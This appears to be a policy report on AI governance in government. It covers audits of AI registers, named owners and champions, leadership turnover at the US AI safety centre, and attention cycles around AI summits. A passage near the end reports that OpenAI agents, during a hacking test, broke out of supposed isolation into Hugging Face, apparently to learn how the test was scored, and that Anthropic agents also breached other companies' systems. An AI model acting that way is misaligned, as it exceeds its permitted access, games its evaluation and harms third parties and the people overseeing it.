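Even a complete official register would miss AI that staff use without permission. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity workers about AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs. National guidance forbids civil servants from putting personal data into public chatbots, but interviewees described council staff secretly using ChatGPT and entering sensitive case notes. One said that council traffic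 to ChatGPT showed well over a thousand users a month. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how widespread this is, but they show how staff practice can depart from a sound official policy.

### Frameworks and action in 135 countries

The broadest audit, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country looked for government frameworks in 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, transparency and safety, and then for evidence that the government had acted on them. They found such evidence in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. The figure was 45% in the Global South, the index's term for developing economies.

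Each case is one policy area in one country, so a broad national strategy can count several times, and the 55% is not the share of frameworks that governments had put into practice. The measure is also fairly generous, because a case counts if there is some evidence of activity, whether or not the activity worked.

Fifty-five countries had frameworks that addressed children's rights and AI, and Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 27 of them. For gender equality, they found it in 24 out of 55. Only 18% of countries required their governments to disclose the algorithms they use, so Britain is ahead of most countries even though its register is sparse.

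Governments also act without a framework. Seventy-one countries had a framework for teaching people about AI, but 106 showed some activity in that area. An audit that begins with a list of legal duties, as the Stanford studies do, measures only whether a government carried out those duties, so it cannot detect useful work done without them.

The figure for developing countries may be lower for more than one reason. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme attributes low scores to conditions such as scarce money, infrastructure and technical staff. Governments that publish fewer documents will also look less active than they are, even when local researchers do the searching.

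### A blueprint that nobody had to follow

Audits of voluntary guidance face a further problem, because an agency may do what the guidance recommends for unrelated reasons. In October 2022 the White House science office released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, five non-binding principles on matters such as safety, privacy and discrimination. A year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold began searching the public records of 15 federal departments for signs of its influence, and they reported the results in *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024).

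Twelve departments had done work in line with at least one principle, but only five mentioned the Blueprint by name. Much of the work had begun before the Blueprint came out. For example, NIST's framework for managing AI risks shares several of the Blueprint's aims and was published in January 2023, but NIST had started on it in July 2021. Treasury appointed a Responsible AI Official in December 2022 as part of its plan to comply with the binding 2020 order.

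Lage and colleagues conclude that the Blueprint had little or no visible effect in its first year. Officials have no reason to cite a voluntary document even when it influences them, so the five mentions may understate its effect. But counting all 12 departments as followers would be a worse mistake, because it would credit the Blueprint with work that started before it existed. Likewise, if a company's tests match a government's voluntary AI testing guidance, auditors need to know what the company did before the guidance came out.

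### Applying the method to safety testing

The audits provide little evidence on whether a duty helps the people it was meant to protect. Gaikwad and colleagues examine this question by distinguishing an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can invoke. They read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's framework requires agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never receives a notice cannot use it to demand one. The state's July 2026 plan assigns owners and dates to the missing protections, so its officials have at least acknowledged the gap.

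Safety testing can produce compliance on paper in a similar way. Suppose a government requires its institute to take part in one joint test a year. The institute could meet the requirement with an easy benchmark that every recent model passes, and an auditor who only checked for a published report would mark the requirement as implemented. To judge whether the work was substantive, the auditor would have to ask whether the test could have revealed a dangerous ability and whether anyone would have acted on the result.

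Missing public evidence is an even bigger problem for safety testing than for AI inventories, because there are often legitimate reasons to keep test results secret. The US centre, for example, shares its results with companies in confidence. Under the rules that Lawrence and colleagues used, a duty to do this would probably count as unknown, whether or not the centre's staff were still testing models. GAO could find out by requesting the centre's internal records, and it could report the number of completed tests without publishing their contents.

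## Named owners and champions

An agency that appoints a Chief AI Officer makes one person responsible for its AI duties, but that person may lack the time, authority or interest to carry them out. A *named owner* is the one official formally answerable for delivering a programme. If the work is late, a minister or a legislative committee knows whom to ask. A *champion* uses their own time, reputation and contacts to push the programme through, whether or not they hold the formal post. A *policy entrepreneur* promotes an idea until a government adopts it, often before the programme has an owner. Few people fill all three roles.

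The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a named owner. Her official NIST profile, *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her duties as running the institute and coordinating its work with other AI programmes across government. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, is closer to a policy entrepreneur. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. A champion could be much more junior, such as an engineer who takes it upon herself to persuade an AI company to lend a model for a joint test.

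### Work that committees leave undone

Committee members usually speak for the organisations that sent them, and none can overrule the others. Suppose an AI company wants to cut a passage about its model from the 20-page guide to testing models for hacking abilities, and a partner institute abroad wants to keep it. A committee can keep postponing the question to the next monthly meeting. An owner can hear both sides, decide the same afternoon and take the blame if the decision is wrong. The owner's authority doesn't extend beyond their own organisation, so resolving a dispute with an intelligence agency still takes persuasion or a call to a minister.

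Owners and champions also chase clearances. If each of the guide's eight reviewers has a one in ten chance of going silent for six months, the silences add almost five months on average. An owner who notices each silence after a month and gets an answer by telephoning the reviewer cuts the average delay to less than one month (eight reviews, times one tenth, times one month), without anyone changing their mind about the text.

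A programme needs someone to defend its budget, because officials often settle budgets in small meetings where a programme with no advocate is easy to cut. Committee members can write a letter of support, but each must first protect their own employer's budget.

Recruiting also depends partly on who is in charge, since a researcher with a well-paid offer from an AI company will want to know whom they would work for and whether that person will stay. In 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added five people to the US centre's leadership, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and Mark Latonero as head of international engagement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). They joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, to form a team of seven. The announcement does not show whether Kelly,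 Raimondo or the work attracted the five new members.

An owner's least visible job is remembering why people made their choices. Minutes usually record what a committee decided but often leave out the options it rejected. Suppose testers run every task ten times because five runs gave unstable scores. A new director who sees only the cost may cut the runs to five, and the scores will become unstable again.

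When the person who did these jobs leaves, the programme may look healthy for a while because staff are still finishing work the old director approved. Then a company asks whether an informal promise about confidentiality still holds, and nobody knows what the director promised. People who lost an argument reopen it. Job candidates wait to see who takes over. An acting director can sign routine papers but has good reason to leave a three-year plan or a senior appointment to the permanent successor, so the decisions that take longest to show results are the most likely to be delayed.

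Even moderate turnover makes such handovers common. If an owner has a one in three chance of leaving each year, the chance that they stay for all of a two-year programme is about 44%, and for a four-year programme about 20%. Joint tests are more likely to lose an owner because they need one at several institutes at the same time. With three institutes, the chance that all three owners are still there after one year is about 30%.

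### Evidence from inventions, schools and public projects

Donald Schön, an American scholar of organisations, made the best-known claim about champions in *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). Drawing on radical military inventions, he concluded that "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". He argued that organisations resist disruptive ideas too strongly for ordinary support to overcome, so someone has to be willing to fail in public. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a collection of cases. It is also hard to disprove, because if an idea with a determined supporter fails, one can always say that the supporter was not determined enough.

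Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins used a more careful design in *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990). They compared 25 champions with 25 matched colleagues who were not champions. The champions were more inclined to take risks, tried to influence others more often and used a wider variety of tactics. This is good evidence that champions behave differently from their colleagues, but not that projects with champions succeed more often, because the study compared people rather than projects.

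Michael Mintrom's *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997) comes closer to testing an effect. Mintrom studied school choice, policies that let parents pick among schools, across 48 American states. He used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state which has not yet acted will do so in a given year. Policy entrepreneurs significantly raised the chances that a legislature would consider school choice and that it would approve it. The comparison included states without an entrepreneur, which removes the worst problem with Schön's cases. Entrepreneurs may still have put more effort into states where they expected to win, though. Mintrom's outcome was also a vote in a legislature, whereas AI safety programmes mostly stall after a government has approved them.

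The British government calls the official in charge of a major project its *senior responsible owner*, and since 2014 these officials have had to answer to Parliament for delivery. Universal Credit, a project to merge six welfare payments into one, shows that naming an owner achieves little if the owner keeps changing. In *Universal Credit: early progress* (2013), the National Audit Office, which audits spending for Parliament, reported that the project had already had five senior responsible owners. By then the department running it had written off £34 million of new software.

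Turnover contributed to the waste, but it was also partly a response to problems the project already had. A government review raised serious concerns early in 2013, and ministers then brought in a new leader to reset the project.

British officials also leave projects that are going well. In *Moving On* (2019), Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, traced much of the movement to pay and promotion rules that reward people for changing jobs. They estimated that excessive turnover costs £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That estimate excludes most of the effects that matter here, such as a standard being published a year late because its third owner had to learn the subject.

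Christopher Piper and David Lewis's *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023) found that persistent vacancies in top posts at American agencies were associated with worse performance. The vacancies may not be the cause, because presidents do not leave posts empty at random. A president who cares little about an agency may also neglect its budget and ignore its advice, and that wider neglect could explain the poor performance. The finding also concerns posts that require Senate confirmation. The director of NIST needs it, but the director of the US centre does not, so the Commerce Department could fill that job without a Senate vote.

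Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger's *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018) gives reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough. They surveyed management practices in 63 Nigerian civil service organisations and matched the results to engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects. Completion rates were 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more autonomy, and 14% lower where organisations relied on incentives and monitoring by one standard deviation more. Rasul and Rogger suggest that when officials have many tasks, poorly targeted incentives lead them to favour the ones their superiors measure.

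These results are also correlations, and well construction is easier to inspect than language model testing. But they give a reason to doubt the common remedy of appointing an owner and demanding weekly reports while keeping every decision at ministerial level. That adds monitoring without adding autonomy, and on the Nigerian evidence it could make things worse.

### The US centre's directors

The US centre has had more changes at the top than any of these studies would need to predict trouble.

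| Director | In post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Left just over two weeks after President Trump took office |
| Collin Burns | 20 to 23 April 2026 | Removed after four days, according to press accounts |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned after three months |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still acting on 8 November 2026 |

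Kelly ran the institute for its first working year. She oversaw agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Dastin reported for Reuters, and worked with similar bodies abroad. The South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* called her "a face of US AI policy on the world stage". Contacts like hers are hard to hand over, and she left days before governments met in Paris for an AI summit.

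Two weeks after Kelly left, news outlets reported that the administration planned cuts at NIST. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, published in *Fortune*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". He was wrong, but the effect of Kelly's departure is hard to study on its own because the institute lost its director, the president's support and perhaps some of its staff within a month.

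Press accounts of the later changes name no director for the more than 14 months between Kelly and Burns. NIST, which oversees the centre, also had a temporary head. Craig Burkhardt became its acting director in January 2025, and Axios (2025) expected a 210-day legal limit on acting service to run out around August. The limit does not bind in the same way while a nomination is before the Senate, and Burkhardt remained acting director until Raman arrived in mid-2026, according to MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*. In June 2025, when the Commerce Department remade the centre, NIST (2025) also listed an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of its Standards Coordination Office.

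Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he knew the models the centre tests. Accounts of his removal conflict. Sources familiar with the matter told Mitchell in April that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by Slashdot (2026), reported that he started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The *Post*'s anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. One source added that some senior White House figures had not been briefed before the department picked him.

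If that source is right, the department missed a clearance point. It chose quickly because it did not consult everyone who could reverse the choice, and the centre then lost a director with recent experience of building the models. Consulting those people first might have saved the appointment, or at least kept the refusal private.

Fall knew government much better. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) also lists three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, then a job advising the deputy secretary of commerce. On paper, his formal post and many contacts could have made him both owner and champion.

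He held the post for three months, during which other officials handled much of the important business. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the centre, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes. An owner whom other officials bypass is still accountable for the programme but has much less power to deliver it.

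The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July and gave no public reason. A department official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". In April, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall to Mitchell as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning an interim post. Both statements could be true if the department, having just lost Burns, wanted someone reliable at once but did not want to tell companies and staff that he would soon leave.

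If Fall resigned from a permanent job, something may have gone wrong between April and July. If everyone inside knew he was filling in, his departure was expected, and the failure was that nobody had a successor ready. The timing of the search fits the interim account fairly well. The Commerce Secretary swore Raman in as NIST's director on 30 June, and by 20 July Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department may have waited so that the new director could choose his own deputy.

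Raman became acting director while keeping his main job as head of NIST. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a notice from the body that coordinates American standards work, confirms that he was leading both organisations in September. He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, and his research covered atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. Most of the Chief AI Officers in the 2024 audit also held another post, but Raman's is larger than most of theirs because NIST covers measurement and standards for the whole economy.

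In July the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

By then it was also less clear who was in charge. In October President Trump named four officials, not including Raman, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Raman remains the named owner, but if he and the White House disagree about a test, the staff have to satisfy both and have no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

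Some supporters of the change argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A powerful patron can provide both, and a small office inside a large department may badly need one. But a president or White House adviser gives a programme attention only while it serves their other aims, and can withdraw that attention without leaving their post.

### Matching outputs to directors

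The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are the achievement most plausibly credited to one director. Kelly oversaw them, and negotiating with a company requires someone who can make commitments on the institute's behalf. But the companies had their own reasons to sign, including the voluntary safety pledges that leading developers had made to the Biden administration.

The agreements also outlasted her. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* describes the centre testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models early in the Trump administration. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's activities. A signed agreement, unlike most understandings based on trust between two people, does not need its negotiator to stay.

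The draft testing guidance AI 800-2 counts against the view that the centre's troubles come from its lack of a director. It was out by March 2026, before Burns or Fall had arrived and while NIST itself had an acting head. The draft evidently had enough support to be written and issued. Voluntary guidance from one agency also depends less on having someone to win over outsiders.

By the time Fall left after three months, the centre had published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had also tested Anthropic's safeguards around the time the government restricted the company's newest models. Anthropic, not the centre, reported that the centre's researchers had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", a remark Mitchell quoted in July. Fall may have helped by getting people access or protecting their time. But the staff, the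 agreements and at least some of the methods were there before him, and three months is too short to separate his contribution from theirs.

The end of published test reports is a harder case. Congress began asking about it in August, just after Fall left, which fits the idea that the centre lost the person who would have argued for publication. Yet an acting director can publish, and Raman, who also runs NIST, has more formal authority than Fall had. The best available comparison is the earlier gap, when the centre went more than a year without a director whom the press could name and still issued public guidance. It then had an acting director from July 2026 and stopped publishing its research. The centre lacked a permanent director in both periods, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must have differed, such as the orders from above, the staff who had left or the sensitivity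 of the results.

The lack of a permanent director may still have made those problems harder to resist. Someone with a secure post and a public reputation can object to an instruction, or embarrass their superiors by resigning. An acting head whose main job depends on the same superiors takes a greater risk by objecting. Nobody has shown that this happened at the centre, but Congress could check by asking who decided to stop publishing and whether anyone objected.

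### Credit, blame and dependence

Champions are easier to recognise once a programme has succeeded, because people who worked on it remember who fought for it and see that person's persistence as foresight. An equally persistent official whose programme failed is likely to be remembered as stubborn, or not written about at all. Charles Wayne, who ran speech-technology evaluations at DARPA, the American defence research agency, is a famous champion partly because those evaluations lasted. A fair test would have to identify champions at the start of many programmes, record what they did, and then see which programmes succeeded. Mintrom's study of the states comes closest, but it follows a policy only as far as the vote.

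Departures are just as hard to interpret, because good people leave programmes that are already failing. They often know about a lost budget or a blocked report long before the public does. Outsiders see the resignation before they see the programme go quiet, and wrongly conclude that the first caused the second. Fall's exit could fit this pattern, but CyberScoop and others had no details of why he left.

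Burns's removal is easier to interpret in one respect. The White House objected to his former employer and not to anything the centre had done, according to press accounts, so the centre's performance cannot explain his removal. But he was there for only four days, too short a time to show what he would have done with the job. Kelly left when the president changed, so any effect of losing her can't be separated from the effect of new orders. None of the three exits comes close to isolating the effect of losing a leader.

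Depending on one person, however capable, is a fault in a programme, because illness, a better job or an election can remove them in a week. The usual protection is a deputy who knows the same people and history. If the director and deputy each have an independent one in three chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is one in nine.

The weak part of that calculation is its assumption that the departures are independent. A new president may replace the director and the deputy in the same month, and staff who joined because of a particular leader may follow that leader out. A deputy from the permanent civil service therefore protects continuity better than a second political appointee. A written record of decisions also helps, provided it gives the reasons and the rejected options. Neither measure would have kept Kelly or Burns in post, but with them the next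 director, permanent or acting, could have started by reading why the testers run each task ten times.

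## Attention cycles

A programme with a settled director and good records can still stall if ministers lose interest in it. Their interest helps to found a new body, protects its budget and gets slow departments to answer its letters. But it is often strongest in the first months, when the body has nothing to publish yet. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how government attention rises and falls, mostly in areas such as pollution, crime and poverty.

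### Why public concern fades

The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about a problem rises and falls in a fairly regular pattern, largely regardless of how serious the problem is. He called this the *issue-attention cycle* and gave it five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public has not noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
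3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, anxious or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional returns to prominence.

Downs expected only some problems to go through these stages. They usually harm only a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. AI safety fits the first two conditions fairly well so far, since few people have been victims of an AI system's mistakes and millions use the products. It fits the third badly, because runaway software makes a good news story. By Downs's reasoning, attention should return to AI more often than to public transport, one of his examples.

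Downs also claimed that bodies created at the height of concern "almost always persist". He pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty and still open in 1972. The government replaced it with a new agency in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981. But Head Start, one of the office's best-known programmes, had already moved to another department and survived both closures.

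### Kingdon's policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied why a government acts at one moment and not another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that mostly run separately. The problem stream contains the conditions people want the government to fix. The policy stream contains proposals specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The political stream contains elections, the public mood and the ambitions of leaders. When all three come together, a *policy window* opens, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

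Britain's institute is an example. By autumn 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a public issue and prominent researchers were warning of disaster. Specialists had already proposed that governments test the most capable models, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject. The government could therefore announce an institute within months.

Kingdon thought policy windows close quickly, sometimes because people feel they have dealt with the problem. A minister who has just founded an institute can reasonably claim to have acted, even though its staff have not yet tested anything. The announcement may therefore reduce the pressure needed to get the institute's first guidance approved.

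### Long stability and sudden jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones combined limited attention with the workings of government in a theory they called *punctuated equilibrium*, in which long periods of stability are interrupted by occasional sudden changes. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), explains how this happens. Presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists, who mostly make small adjustments. When leaders turn to an issue, newcomers join the argument and may rewrite the rules. The leaders then move on, but the new rules and organisations often stay.

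American crime policy changed this way. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell which increase had started the others, because each encouraged the rest.

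How people see an issue also affects who gets involved. While Americans associated nuclear power with economic progress and expertise, specialists controlled the policy. Opponents weakened that control by drawing attention to accidents and environmental damage. Similarly, a government can see a capable AI model as a hazard to test or as an advantage over a rival country, and its view affects which agencies gain influence.

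Budgets provide a numerical test of the theory. Baumgartner and colleagues took 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted them for inflation and calculated how much each changed every year, which gives up to 3,360 changes. If budgets responded smoothly to many small, independent pressures, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, or *normal distribution*, and only about nine of the 3,360 would be more than three standard deviations from the average.

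The actual chart had a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, fewer moderate changes than a bell curve predicts, and more extreme ones. Statisticians measure this shape by its *kurtosis*:

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here x is a yearly change, μ is the average change, σ is the standard deviation, and E means the average over all the changes. The fourth power weights extreme values very heavily. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value means rare, large changes account for more of the spread.

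The result fits punctuated equilibrium, but other processes can produce the same shape. Suppose that yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2% in 90 of 100 programmes and 20% in the other ten. Each programme's changes follow a bell curve around zero, and none has a sudden burst of attention. The pooled changes still have a kurtosis of about 25. In 2020, Jones himself, with Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig, urged care over a similar inference, identifying a mathematical law in budgets from the look of a graph. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises their argument. The budget test is therefore better at ruling out smooth adjustment than at proving that attention causes the jumps.

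In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that institutional friction, or procedural resistance to change, increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This finding matters more for standards. A minister can change the subject of a speech overnight, but the committee that has to approve a technical document will take much longer to change course, in either direction.

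### Three years of work and one year of attention

A timetable with assumed figures shows why this difference is a problem for a new programme. Suppose a minister founds an institute when public concern is highest and asks it for a testing standard.

| Work | Months | Is the minister still paying attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a director and staff | 1 to 9 | Yes |
| Research and write a draft | 10 to 21 | Only until month 12 |
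| Consult and revise | 22 to 30 | No |
| Get final approvals | 31 to 36 | No |

The minister's attention lasts long enough to help with hiring and the first quarter of the drafting. The institute needs final approvals from other departments about two years after the minister has moved on. Those departments may have agreed to the project because the minister was watching, and they now have less reason to read a long draft.

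Three years is realistic for at least some standards. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request to its adoption, and even the Network's voluntary guidance took about two years. No comparable measurement exists of how long ministers pay attention to AI, so the one-year figure is a guess.

Another incident could revive the minister's interest before the draft needs approval. Suppose incidents happen at random, once every two years on average, and each brings one year of attention. The chance that at least one has happened in the past 12 months is 1 − e^(−12/24), or about 39%. On these assumptions, the minister would probably not be paying attention at that point. The institute could reduce this risk by publishing a short first guide within a year, or by asking other departments to agree to the scope while the minister is still involved.

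### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are a public record of what governments wanted from AI safety work at each stage. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for a shared understanding of the risks from the most capable models. The participants also backed a scientific report on those risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

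The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusiveness to the agenda alongside safety, but it also produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to prepare proposals by the same date for thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards.

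The closing statement of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and the environment, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and wider access. Its declaration relied on voluntary measures, and the United States and China both endorsed it.

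| Summit and commitment | Follow-up date | Who was responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: a scientific report on AI risks | The next summit | Bengio, with staff from UK AISI | Interim report in May 2024, full report in January 2025 |
| Bletchley: governments test models before release | None | National institutes, where they exist | Some tests under voluntary agreements |
| Seoul: companies publish risk frameworks | The Paris summit | Each company, with no official checking | Some companies published on time, others did not |
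| Seoul: thresholds for severe risks | The Paris summit | No named body | The Paris statement set no thresholds |
| Seoul: institutes work together | None | The institutes themselves | Governments launched the Network in November 2024 |
| Paris: inclusive and sustainable AI | None for the statement as a whole | No single body | Too general to check |
| New Delhi: wider access to AI | No binding date | Voluntary participants | Too early to judge |

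The scientific report had a deadline, a named leader and a staff, and it was ready in time for both summits that followed. The thresholds had a deadline but no owner, and they disappeared. This is consistent with the case for named owners, although the thresholds were also the harder task, because governments have to settle their disagreements to set a threshold, while scientists can describe theirs in a report. The institutes also formed the Network without a deadline, perhaps because it required little of them and each wanted partners.

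Governments dropped "safety" from the summits' names while public concern about AI, by one US measure, stayed near its peak. A decline in concern therefore does not explain the change. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked American adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025.

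Pew's question does not measure how much people care about AI compared with prices or immigration, so AI may still have become less pressing for politicians. Each host country also picked its own theme, and the American position changed after the 2024 election. Downs's cycle may fit ministers and summit organisers better than the public.

### The return of attention in 2026

Attention to safety returned abruptly in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) from OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*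 (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios. Later that month, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, 12 weeks after the attack.

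The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most vivid of several causes of the new concern, and not every action after July was a response to it. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that this work had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic had also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. In September its chief executive called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts.

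Kingdon's streams help explain the form of the response. The problem was suddenly obvious, and specialists had years of proposals for mandatory testing and incident reporting. But the president had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Voluntary promises and a coordinating group suited his politics much better than a new regulator would have.

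### Agencies created at a peak

Agencies and their programmes can survive after the alarm that prompted them fades. The main evidence comes from *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985). Downs had relied on his own impressions of environmental politics, whereas Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 and sorted them into 16 policy areas.

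They distinguished new organisations from *successions*, in which the government replaces an organisation with another that does similar work, and *terminations*, in which it closes one without replacing it. Their tables add up to 786 new organisations and 973 successions, which leaves about 312 terminations. The government therefore replaced organisations about three times as often as it closed them without a replacement.

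Changes to government organisations came in waves, and almost every policy area had one decade with far more of them than any other. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards than before. Replacements also made up a larger share of changes after a wave. In commerce, they rose from 38% in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments make mistakes when they create many organisations quickly, and then have to rearrange them.

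They also compared these waves with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of 12 policy areas, public concern and organisational change peaked in the same decade. In four more, organisational change peaked in the following decade. Governments evidently keep working on a problem after public concern has peaked.

This is good evidence that a fall in attention does not usually end government activity, but weaker evidence about what happens to any one agency. Peters and Hogwood counted events rather than following each organisation from creation to end. David Lewis did follow them for *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), and found that 62% of the American agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. He counted major reorganisations as well as closures, so the two studies are compatible, because government can stay active in a policy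 area while many of the organisations in it close or change radically.

Decades are also a coarse measure for AI. Peters and Hogwood would have grouped everything from the Bletchley summit to the Super Intelligence Force into a single decade, since it all happened within three years. Their findings still fit the US centre quite well, since the government has renamed it twice without closing it, but a centre can survive in this way while its work stalls.

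### The Super Intelligence Force beside the US centre

The Super Intelligence Force tests whether new attention restarts an existing programme or creates another body beside it. Trump announced an "AI Force" a couple of weeks before giving it its final name, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

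The group's stated purpose is to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead in AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group also handles the government's dealings with outsiders, including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. Neither task includes testing models, so the Force does not directly replace the US centre.

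The two bodies' work overlaps on AI incidents. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter includes reviewing how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI failures, and recommending improvements. The US centre has already issued guidance on such incidents and has been in contact for years with the companies that would have to report them. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which has that experience.

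By early November, the new attention had done little visible good for the centre, which still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, according to ABC News. In October, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the front page of the administration's AI website, promoted scientific research, data centres, exports and education. It mentioned neither the centre nor the Force, so the centre's omission is weak evidence of neglect.

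So far, the response to the July attack has produced a new body without restarting the old one. That could change when the Force reports on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It has 120 days, which puts the deadline at 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. The Force can plausibly finish its report while the president is still interested, but a body that takes three years to write a standard cannot count on that interest lasting.

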